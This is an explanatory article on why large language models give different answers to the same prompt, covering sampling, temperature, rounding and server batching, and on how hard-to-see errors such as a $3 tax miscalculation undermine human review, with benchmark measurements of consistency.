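# Inconsistent answers and hard-to-see errors in generative AI: effects on trust and review

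## What it means for a generative model to be reliable

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, code or images in response to a request, called a prompt. The most widely used kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learns to write from very large collections of text. People use language models to write software, draft long documents and answer questions in fields such as tax and law. The results are hard to depend on because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and can make mistakes that leave the output looking correct. Careful users therefore check the output, but both problems make checking harder.

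### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for researchers (Barolo, 2026). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far, including the prompt. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

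The model computes a probability for each token, then picks one in a separate step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the pick to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but it hits the others too. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. It makes each probability p proportional to p to the power 1/T. In Barolo's example, "participants" starts out 2.7 times as likely as "students". At a temperature of 0.5 it is 7.1 times as likely, and at a temperature of 2 it is only 1.6 times as likely.

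Setting the temperature to 0 selects greedy decoding, which in theory gives the same text every time. Outputs from commercial services still vary because of the hardware's arithmetic and the way servers group requests. Many users also cannot choose the temperature. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do not offer the setting.

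Each token the model picks becomes part of the text it uses to choose the next one, so two answers that first differ by a single word can end up very different. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps in a row, random sampling would pick it all ten times in about one of every 2,900 attempts.

No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Aboulalaâ points out that the basic training goal is to give high probability to text that resembles the training data, and that high probability means "typical, not correct". Later training that rewards right answers has made models much better at mathematics and code, but they still write by picking likely tokens.

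### One tax question, ten answers

A head of household with a taxable income of $26,000 owed $2,792 in US federal income tax for 2024. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on 51 tax returns, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave $2,789. The model had taken 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the remaining $9,450. The arithmetic is correct, and most people think the tax works this way, but for incomes under $100,000 the tax authority requires taxpayers to use a printed table with one figure for each $50 band of income. The table's figure for this income is $3 higher than the model's answer.

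Suppose three models each answer the question ten times. The first gives $2,792 every time, the second gives $2,789 every time, and the third gives $2,792 seven times and $2,789 three times.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Consistency is how much the answers from repeated runs on the same input agree, whether or not those answers are right. For someone who has to use the answers, a reliable model is one that is right every time they depend on it, which requires both accuracy and consistency.

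Researchers put numbers on these ideas in different ways. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measure what they call stability: the share of runs that return the most common answer. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. That score is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Rivet, a tax technology vendor, counts how often a model gets a question right five times in a row. Applied to the three imaginary models, with runs that do not influence one another, the measures come out like this:

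| Ten answers | Accuracy | Most common answer's share | Rabanser score | Chance of five right in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,792 every time | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| $2,789 every time | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| $2,792 seven times, $2,789 three times | 70% | 70% | 0.16 | 17% |

A user who asks only once learns almost none of this. The always-right model gives them the correct figure, but nothing in the answer shows that the next one will be correct too. The always-wrong model gives them a wrong figure with no sign of error. The variable model has a 70% chance of giving them the correct figure, and its answer looks settled either way. Asking again helps only with the variable model, where two answers disagree 42% of the time. The always-wrong model would give the same wrong figure every time, so agreement between runs is evidence of consistency but only weak evidence of accuracy.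 A confident tone doesn't help much either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish stability from confidence, which is how certain a model is that a single answer is correct.

Two agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they handle each task. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that are both right 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other succeeds 60% of the time on every task. A company can find the tasks that the first agent gets wrong and give them to people, but it can't do this with the second, which could fail on any task. In another of their examples, an airline's agent approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two under the same policy, so two customers with the same claim could get opposite decisions.

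Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs separate attention because current models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks. They grant that a model that is always right would also always be consistent. The case for treating consistency separately therefore weakens as models become very accurate, though more slowly than one might expect. At 99% accuracy, a user who asks 100 unrelated questions has only a 37% chance of getting 100 right answers.

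Engineers often mean something broader by reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask whether a system does its job dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions, and whether there is evidence that it does. On that view, a benchmark average measures only a system's capability.

### When variation is welcome

Two outputs can be worded differently and still give the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, count matching text and matching answers separately. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer", for example, match only in their answer. Every run can therefore be correct even if no two outputs are identical. A human reader will hardly notice the differences in wording, but they may break a program that expects a fixed format.

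Some work benefits from variation in substance as well. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of brainstorming, where a tool that returned the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but serve its purpose poorly. Drafting is similar. As *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out, there is seldom one right way to summarise a document or write an email. The paper also cites several studies in which people who used AI tools produced more uniform work, so too little variation is a problem too. Greedy decoding makes it worse because it tends to produce flat text that gets stuck repeating itself. Barolo's rule of thumb for researchers is a temperature of 0.3 to 0.7 for tasks that need consistency, such as sorting texts into categories, and 1.0 to 1.5 for exploring ideas.

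Other tasks require a model to give every user the same answer. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) lists company policies for new employees, warranty coverage and financial disclosures as examples. The same firm may still want varied output for other tasks, such as writing ten different slogans.

Hard legal questions fall somewhere between. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert compare pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently from run to run. A litigant would probably not call that reasonable disagreement, though others could. Their paper mentions a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody case by coin toss.

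### Obvious and subtle errors

Some errors are obvious the first time the output is used. Others are subtle, meaning that the output looks correct and ordinary reading or a quick test does not reveal the error. If a model writes a script to add up a month's sales and misspells the name of a function, the script stops with an error message. If the script instead counts refunds as sales, it runs and prints a total that is a few percent too high. To find that error, the user would have to work out the total another way or check how the code handles refunds.

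The $2,789 answer is the same kind of error. It is close to the right figure, and anyone who redoes the sum will get $2,789 again. Such near misses were common in the tax test, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line exactly right on 32% of returns and within $5 on 52%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones do better on many tasks, but the example still shows why a plausible number is weak evidence of a correct answer. How hard an error is to spot also depends on the reader. A tax preparer with the printed table open would catch the $3 error in seconds.

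A correct result can also hide a bad method. Pan and colleagues count a right answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. If the income in the tax question were $26,025, the method that ignores the table would give $2,792, the same figure as the table. A reviewer who tested the model on that income would pass it, but the model would then give a taxpayer with $26,000 the wrong figure.

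### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the output will be right, while reliance is using the output, whether or not the user trusts it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, takes this distinction from Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two often go together, but an accountant who doubts a tool may still submit its figures to meet a deadline. The health study also cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI without affecting how much they trust it, so a survey of trust cannot replace a record of what people do. Some philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance, a debate that *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) discusses. On their view, trusting an AI system's medical advice may differ in kind from relying on a boat to float.

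Appropriate reliance means using the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In their review of 22 experimental studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) contrast this with the failures of over-reliance, when users accept incorrect advice, and under-reliance, when they reject correct advice. They add that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results but is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately, because they would accept wrong answers too.

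The three imaginary tax models call for different behaviour. Users can safely accept every answer from the always-right model, and once somebody has found the mistake they can reject every answer from the always-wrong one. With the variable model, users have to judge each answer separately, because accepting all ten would let in three wrong answers and rejecting all ten would throw away seven right ones.

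### Where the two problems meet

Review means that a person checks each AI answer before anyone uses it. People review the output of ordinary software much less, because they expect a program to give the same output for the same input. Developers of tax software, for example, turn the rules into code that produces the same return from the same inputs every time. Most bugs in ordinary programs also repeat, so one careful check can expose a mistake and one repair can remove it for everybody. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme write that most lawyers, judges and law clerks assume that tools built on language models work the same way. People who assume this overlook non-determinism, the property of a system that can return different outputs for the same input and settings.

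Because the model is non-deterministic, a reviewer who checks one output learns little about the next. If the variable tax model gave the right figure this morning, the chance that it does so this afternoon is still 70%. Reviewers can also miss subtle errors. Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 answers from this model and notices half of the 30 wrong ones. The other 15 get through and make up 18% of the answers the reviewer accepts.

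The two problems are worse together because they distort the reviewer's own record of how often the model is right. If the model is right 70 times out of 100 and the reviewer misses half the errors, the reviewer will believe it was right 85 times. Five answers in a row will all seem correct 44% of the time, but all five will be correct only 17% of the time. A reviewer who checks less after a good run, as most people would, is relying on a record that looks better than it should because of the missed errors.

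Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may be enough where a person approves the output before it takes effect. For example, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant even though it should not run alone. This holds only to the extent that the person catches the failures. Sarkar and colleagues think people are very likely to accept AI output that contains no obvious errors, which would include output with subtle ones. Human approval is probably an even weaker safeguard in delegated work, where the user supervises while the model edits files or completes tasks, because the user sees less of how the result was produced.

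## Why the same input produces different outputs

A language model can answer the same prompt differently because it picks tokens at random, because the hardware rounds numbers differently when the server is busier, or because a part of the input that the user can't see has changed. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the random picking.

### Sampling

At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula named the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z is a token's logit and T is the temperature, token i gets the probability

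pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model is drafting a reply to a customer, has written "Your refund request was", and has only three tokens to choose from:

| Next token | Logit | exp(z/T) at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/T) at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approved | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 54.60 | 86.7% |
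| denied | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 7.39 | 11.7% |
| delayed | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 1.00 | 1.6% |

Two runs would pick the same word 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 77% of the time at 0.5. Even at 0.5, 12% of customers would read "denied". As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "approved" approaches 100%. At exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so programs use greedy decoding instead.

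A model that picks its words at random can still give repeatable answers. Programs get their random numbers from a generator that computes them from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a guide to an open-source program for running language models on servers, describes how to use different seeds to get different answers to a prompt, with each seed giving the same answer every time. This works only if the model assigns the same probabilities to the possible next words on every run, and they usually vary slightly.

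### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores a number such as a logit with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A computer that keeps three digits would store 1230 + 4 as 1230, and adding another 4 would give 1230 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and it would store 1230 + 8 as 1240. The order of the additions changes the result, although in ordinary arithmetic the total is 1238 either way.

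Real computers keep more digits, but the effect is the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct total of 0.

Language models often run with less precision than that test used. Many use BF16, a 16-bit format that is accurate to a little over two decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

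### How a busy server changes the answer

Producing a token takes an enormous number of additions, and their order depends on how many other people are using the service. Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. To keep them busy, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Requests join and leave the batch after every token, so the batch size can change many times while the model writes one answer.

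*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects a sum. Suppose the chip has two processors and has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If a request arrives alone, one processor adds a and b, the other adds c and d, and the chip combines the results as (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, both processors have enough work without splitting a request, so each adds up whole requests from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. On the three-digit computer, a request with the numbers 1230, 4, 4 and 4 would get 1240 when it arrives alone and 1230 when it arrives with three others.

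These differences carry through to the logits and then to the probabilities. They usually don't change the output, because the most probable token is far ahead of the rest. In a near-tie, however, a tiny change can put a different token first. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in one answer and "have" in the other, and the model then continued from two different texts.

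### The explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects

Engineers often give the simpler explanation that a GPU runs thousands of threads (small parts of a calculation) at once and adds up their results in whatever order they finish, which varies unpredictably. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation and quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues as an example of it.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that language models rarely generate text using GPU programs that let each core add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Such programs can give a different result every time. The programs that generate text normally either let one core do a whole sum or combine the partial sums in a fixed order. As a check, the lab multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. But when it processed one row of a grid alone and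 then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

If a server received exactly the same requests again, batched in the same way, it would give the same answers. Users see different answers because the answers also depend on other people's requests, which they can't see or control. Thinking Machines Lab adds that servers running on other kinds of chip have the same problem.

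Which explanation is right matters because programmers can fix the order of addition, but nobody can easily control the timing of threads. Code is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. To add four numbers, for example, batch-invariant code would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when the batch is full and splitting the sum is unnecessary. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues are useful whichever explanation is right, because the researchers varied the hardware and the batch size, both of which can change the order of addition without random timing.

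### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab then tested the idea on a full-sized model, Qwen3-235B, which is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers and included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the birthplace began, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so the other 72 or more came from later splits. With batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were the same.

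That last result is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, at least for this model and server. If random thread timing had been an important cause, fixing the order of addition within each calculation would probably not have removed every difference. The first split shows that the variation can be harmless, because Queens is part of New York City and both versions are true.

### Which tokens and models vary most

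The near-ties that cause these splits are uncommon. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead of the finished text. They put ten exam questions to each of four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with other questions in the same batch, and repeated each set-up 50 times on four types of GPU. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

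Most of the unstable probabilities were between 0.2 and 0.8. The logits vary by about the same amount at every probability, but the softmax shrinks the effect near 0 and 1. If there are only two possible tokens, raising one token's logit by 0.1 raises its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% to only 99.1%. Variation between runs should therefore appear where several words are plausible, and rarely in the middle of a word or a stock phrase. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in all four models, on all four GPUs, and in smaller models down to 270 million parameters. They suggest that developers could use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how unstable an answer is.

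They also argue that small rounding shifts in token probabilities matter when the temperature is above 0. That is right if a seed fixes the random draws, because a draw near the boundary between two tokens can then select a different one. Without a fixed seed, random sampling probably causes much more variation than rounding does. A token with a 40% chance is passed over about six times in ten, and it makes little difference if rounding changes its chance to 42%.

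In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues studied how rounding affects models' test scores. They ran four open models on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each set-up in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16) and FP32.

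On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16 but didn't vary at all in FP32. The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. The two models in the study that don't reason step by step varied by less than 2 points on the contest.

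The texts differed even when the scores were similar. On the 500 problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models vary more because they write much longer answers and because their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, a 100-token answer would stay the same about 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer would stay the same only about once in 22,000 attempts.

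Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more in larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller ones. The two teams weren't quite measuring the same thing, because Fu's team used a single GPU and changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan's team compared set-ups with several GPUs. Neither team tested the much larger commercial models that most people use.

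More precise arithmetic is one remedy. Yuan and colleagues report that 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) doubles the memory and time a model needs. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. LayerCast doesn't fix the order of addition, so answers can still diverge.

### What deterministic serving costs

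Batch-invariant code can prevent these differences for a given set-up, but it runs more slowly because it can't always use the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a smaller model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. Improving one component cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard software took. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%.

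Measurements from 2026 range from almost no cost to a very large one:

- Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used open-source server program, cut the number of tokens produced per second by up to 74%. In one test with 32 requests, the time to produce the next token for each rose from 19 to 88 milliseconds.
- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request that needed a deterministic answer slowed down everyone else in its batch, and total output fell by 56%.
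- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay, from the system's own developers, who wrote special code for one generation of Nvidia chips.

These figures are compatible. According to *LLM-42*, faster batch-invariant code may be feasible but would take a lot of work for each model and type of chip. EigenAI's developers did roughly that work for their hardware.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids most of the slow code. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the chip always adds numbers in the same order. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits a server with hundreds of requests waiting, but when only one request is active, nearly all the computation goes to dummy entries.

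Deterministic serving is still optional in the main open-source programs. In late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide described the feature as a beta that users must switch on and that may reduce speed. SGLang's version is also off by default. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide adds that results repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

Even then, the guarantee may not hold for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs' deterministic modes by checking whether the logits matched exactly when the server handled the same text in different ways. They varied the batch, and also split prompts into pieces of different sizes and reused stored results from earlier requests, as real servers do to save time. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Google's Gemma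 3. When only the batch changed, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons, depending on a component called the attention backend.

vLLM doesn't list Gemma 3 as a tested model, and Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Most small differences in the logits would never change a word of the output. Still, a firm that switches on a deterministic mode should test it with its own model. Qin and colleagues built a server program, Vosti, with a mathematical proof that the logits stay the same. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

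### Changes the user cannot see

The explanation so far applies when a model receives exactly the same input twice, but in everyday use the input often changes. The user's message is only part of it. The developer of an application usually puts a system prompt before the message, with instructions about the model's role and goals. The application may also add notes from earlier conversations, web pages or the results of other programs. A user may therefore type the same words twice without knowing that the rest of the input has changed.

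Sometimes the answer should change because the underlying information has changed. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers who use its Claude models, gives the example of a model that looks up a stock index when someone asks where it stands today. Repeating an earlier day's answer would be a mistake, as would repeating an old answer about a company's travel policy after someone has edited the policy. But users can't easily tell from the answer alone whether the policy changed, the search found a different page, or the model picked a different word.

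The same input can also produce different outputs because an AI system's tools change. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted which web pages its hosted agents can open (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). An agent can now open an address from the user's message or a search result, but not one that appears only in an attached document. An agent told to check the links in an attached report might therefore have read the linked pages one day and received errors the next.

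Companies also replace the models. Anthropic released four main models in the seven weeks from September 22 to November 9, 2026. Developers can request a particular version by name, but only while the company offers it. On September 30, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose full name includes a September 2025 date. A firm that had tested its prompts on that model had to move them to another and retest them.

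OpenAI explains in a guide to its service that it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, which can alter the output even if the model keeps its name.

### What providers promise

None of the commercial services whose terms are cited here promises identical answers. For several years OpenAI let developers set a seed and returned a "system fingerprint", a code that changed when the servers' configuration did. OpenAI's guide said answers would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. By November 2026, OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, marked both features as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. Its description of the seed still promises only a "best effort" and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

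Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, makes the same limited promise. It also warns that longer outputs will generally be less deterministic, even with a seed. This would be expected if each extra token is another chance for two almost equally likely tokens to switch rank.

Anthropic told developers in 2025 that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. Its current reference page lists no seed or temperature setting. Some older Claude models still accept a temperature, but Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, may return an error if a request sets one. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

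Users of these services therefore have less control over variation than they had a few years ago. An organisation that needs repeatable answers can run an open model on its own machines in a deterministic mode. It would have to accept slower speed and keep the hardware, software and whole input the same, including any retrieved pages. *LLM-42* suggests that the slower speed is why people use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification, and rarely for everyday service.

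### What determinism does not give

Qin and colleagues define determinism as giving the same output for the same prompt, whether or not that output is correct. A deterministic system can therefore give the same wrong answer every time, like an imaginary tax model that always answers $2,789.

With a fixed seed, the tax model that is right seven times out of ten would give the same figure every time it received the same prompt, with a 30% chance that the figure was wrong. Repeatable errors are easier to find and fix, as in ordinary software, but the user would no longer see the disagreement between runs that might have warned them.

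A fully deterministic system guarantees the same answer only for the exact same prompt. "What tax do I owe on $26,000?" and "How much tax is due on $26,000?" mean the same to a taxpayer, but they are different inputs and give different logits. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and with a fixed seed, the same random number can select a different token. Yuan and colleagues list prompt formatting among the things that can change a model's results. Two coworkers who word the question differently could therefore get different answers, and each would get their own answer again whenever they checked.

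## How often repeated answers differ

Researchers measure variation by giving a model the same prompt several times and comparing the outputs. The results depend heavily on whether they compare the full text or only the chosen answer. Atil and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same 250 multiple-choice questions ten times. No question produced ten identical responses, but GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on 95% of the questions.

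### What counts as the same answer

Identical text is the strictest measure of agreement, and the same final answer is a looser one. Code often has no final answer to compare, so researchers run it and compare the outputs. One program might add up a month's sales in a loop while another calls a built-in function, and both would print the same total despite sharing hardly a line. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, ran several programs for the same problem on the same tests and counted how often all the outputs matched. They also counted programs that stopped with the same error message as matching. Programs that match on every test may still behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover.

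Agreement also depends on the number of runs. The imaginary tax model that is right seven times in ten gives the same figure in both of two runs 58% of the time, but in all of ten runs only 3% of the time. Agreement rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

To measure correctness as well as agreement, researchers count how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts.

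### The chance of being right every time

Suppose a model gets a task right with probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts are all right is p to the power k. A model that is right 90% of the time has an 81% chance of getting two in a row right, 66% for four and 43% for eight. To have a 90% chance of getting eight in a row right, it would need to be right 98.7% of the time.

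Researchers call this measure pass^k. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 90% and k at 8, pass^k is about 43% and pass@k is above 99.99%. Ouyang and colleagues left pass@k out of their main results partly because developers are unlikely to keep asking until one program works. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, omits it for a similar reason. Pass@k makes more sense when a program can easily check each attempt and discard the failures.

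Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, they calculate the chance that k runs picked from those n would all be successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to pick four runs and 5 of them avoid the failure, so its pass^4 is 33%.

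This formula works well as an average over many tasks but can mislead for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to pick eight trials avoids both failures. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8 to the power 8, or 17%.

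### Why the average hides unstable tasks

When p is an agent's average success rate over tasks that differ in difficulty, p to the power k underestimates the share of tasks on which the agent can be expected to succeed k times out of k. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time overall. If it has a 90% chance on every task, it can be expected to succeed eight times out of eight on 43% of them. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, the figure is 90%. In the second case, success on one attempt makes success on the next more likely, because it suggests that the task is one of the easy ones.

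Real agents fall between these extremes. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test in operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), reports three runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the agent program Claude Code. Its counts imply this split:

| Tasks | Never solved | Solved in one or two runs | Solved in all three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (32) | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Medium (41) | 23 | 12 | 6 |
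| Hard (34) | 23 | 10 | 1 |

The agent succeeded in about 40% of its attempts at the 32 easy tasks. It solved 7 of them in all three runs and 18 at least once, which is more consistent than the roughly 2 and 25 expected if every task had been equally hard. Still, across all 107 tasks, it solved 47 at least once and only 14 every time. A user who saw it solve a hard task would have had little reason to expect it to do so again.

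### Studies from 2023 to 2025

Ouyang and colleagues asked ChatGPT five times to write a program for each of 829 problems from three collections, using the default temperature of 1. For 76% of the problems in CodeContests, the hardest collection, no test got the same output from all five programs. The share was 51% for APPS and 48% for HumanEval, which asks for short functions. For 40% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another failed every test.

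This kind of disagreement is worse than a difference in wording because most of these problems have one correct output for each test. If two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation but didn't remove it. Longer problem descriptions tended to produce less similar programs and more bugs. Of the 76 research papers on code generation that Ouyang and colleagues reviewed, only 21% took this variation into account.

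In a 2024 study, Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed to minimize variation. On some sets, the accuracy of the best and worst runs still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o answered 88 correctly in at least one of the ten runs but only 44 correctly in all ten. It got 69 right in a typical run, and that score alone would not have shown how much its answers varied. Longer outputs varied more.

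Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, tested models small enough to run on a single GPU, along with three larger ones. They asked each question ten times and called a model consistent if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions. At a temperature of 1, it was consistent on only 50%, yet its overall accuracy of 62% had a standard deviation of just 0.3 points from run to run.

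The three larger models, with roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters, were consistent on 96% to 99% of the questions at the lower temperature. Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99%, but it gave a consistent wrong answer to 29%.

Atil and colleagues had also tested Mixtral 8x7B, and it looked far less stable in their tests. Even at a temperature of 0, it chose the same answer in all ten runs on 7% to 85% of questions, depending on the subject. The two studies used different questions and servers, and Pinhanez and colleagues required only nine matching answers out of ten. Answer length probably mattered too, because they asked for the letter first and usually stopped the model after three tokens, which left little room for the text to diverge.

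Much stronger models, many of which reason at length before answering, have since replaced the ones in these studies. Several benchmarks from 2026 run every task three to six times and report how often a model succeeds on all attempts, which few benchmarks did in 2023.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most detailed measurements of current models come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Google asked each of 18 models the same 544 questions six times. The models had no search or other tools. The questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

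The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but need the same skill, and their correct answers may differ from the original's. To get full marks for a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the 16-answer measure. The table gives results for six of the 18 models. The third column shows the score predicted by raising the single-try score to the fourth power.

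| Model | One try | Four tries, predicted | Four tries, measured | All 16 answers in a family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 87.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 48.8% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

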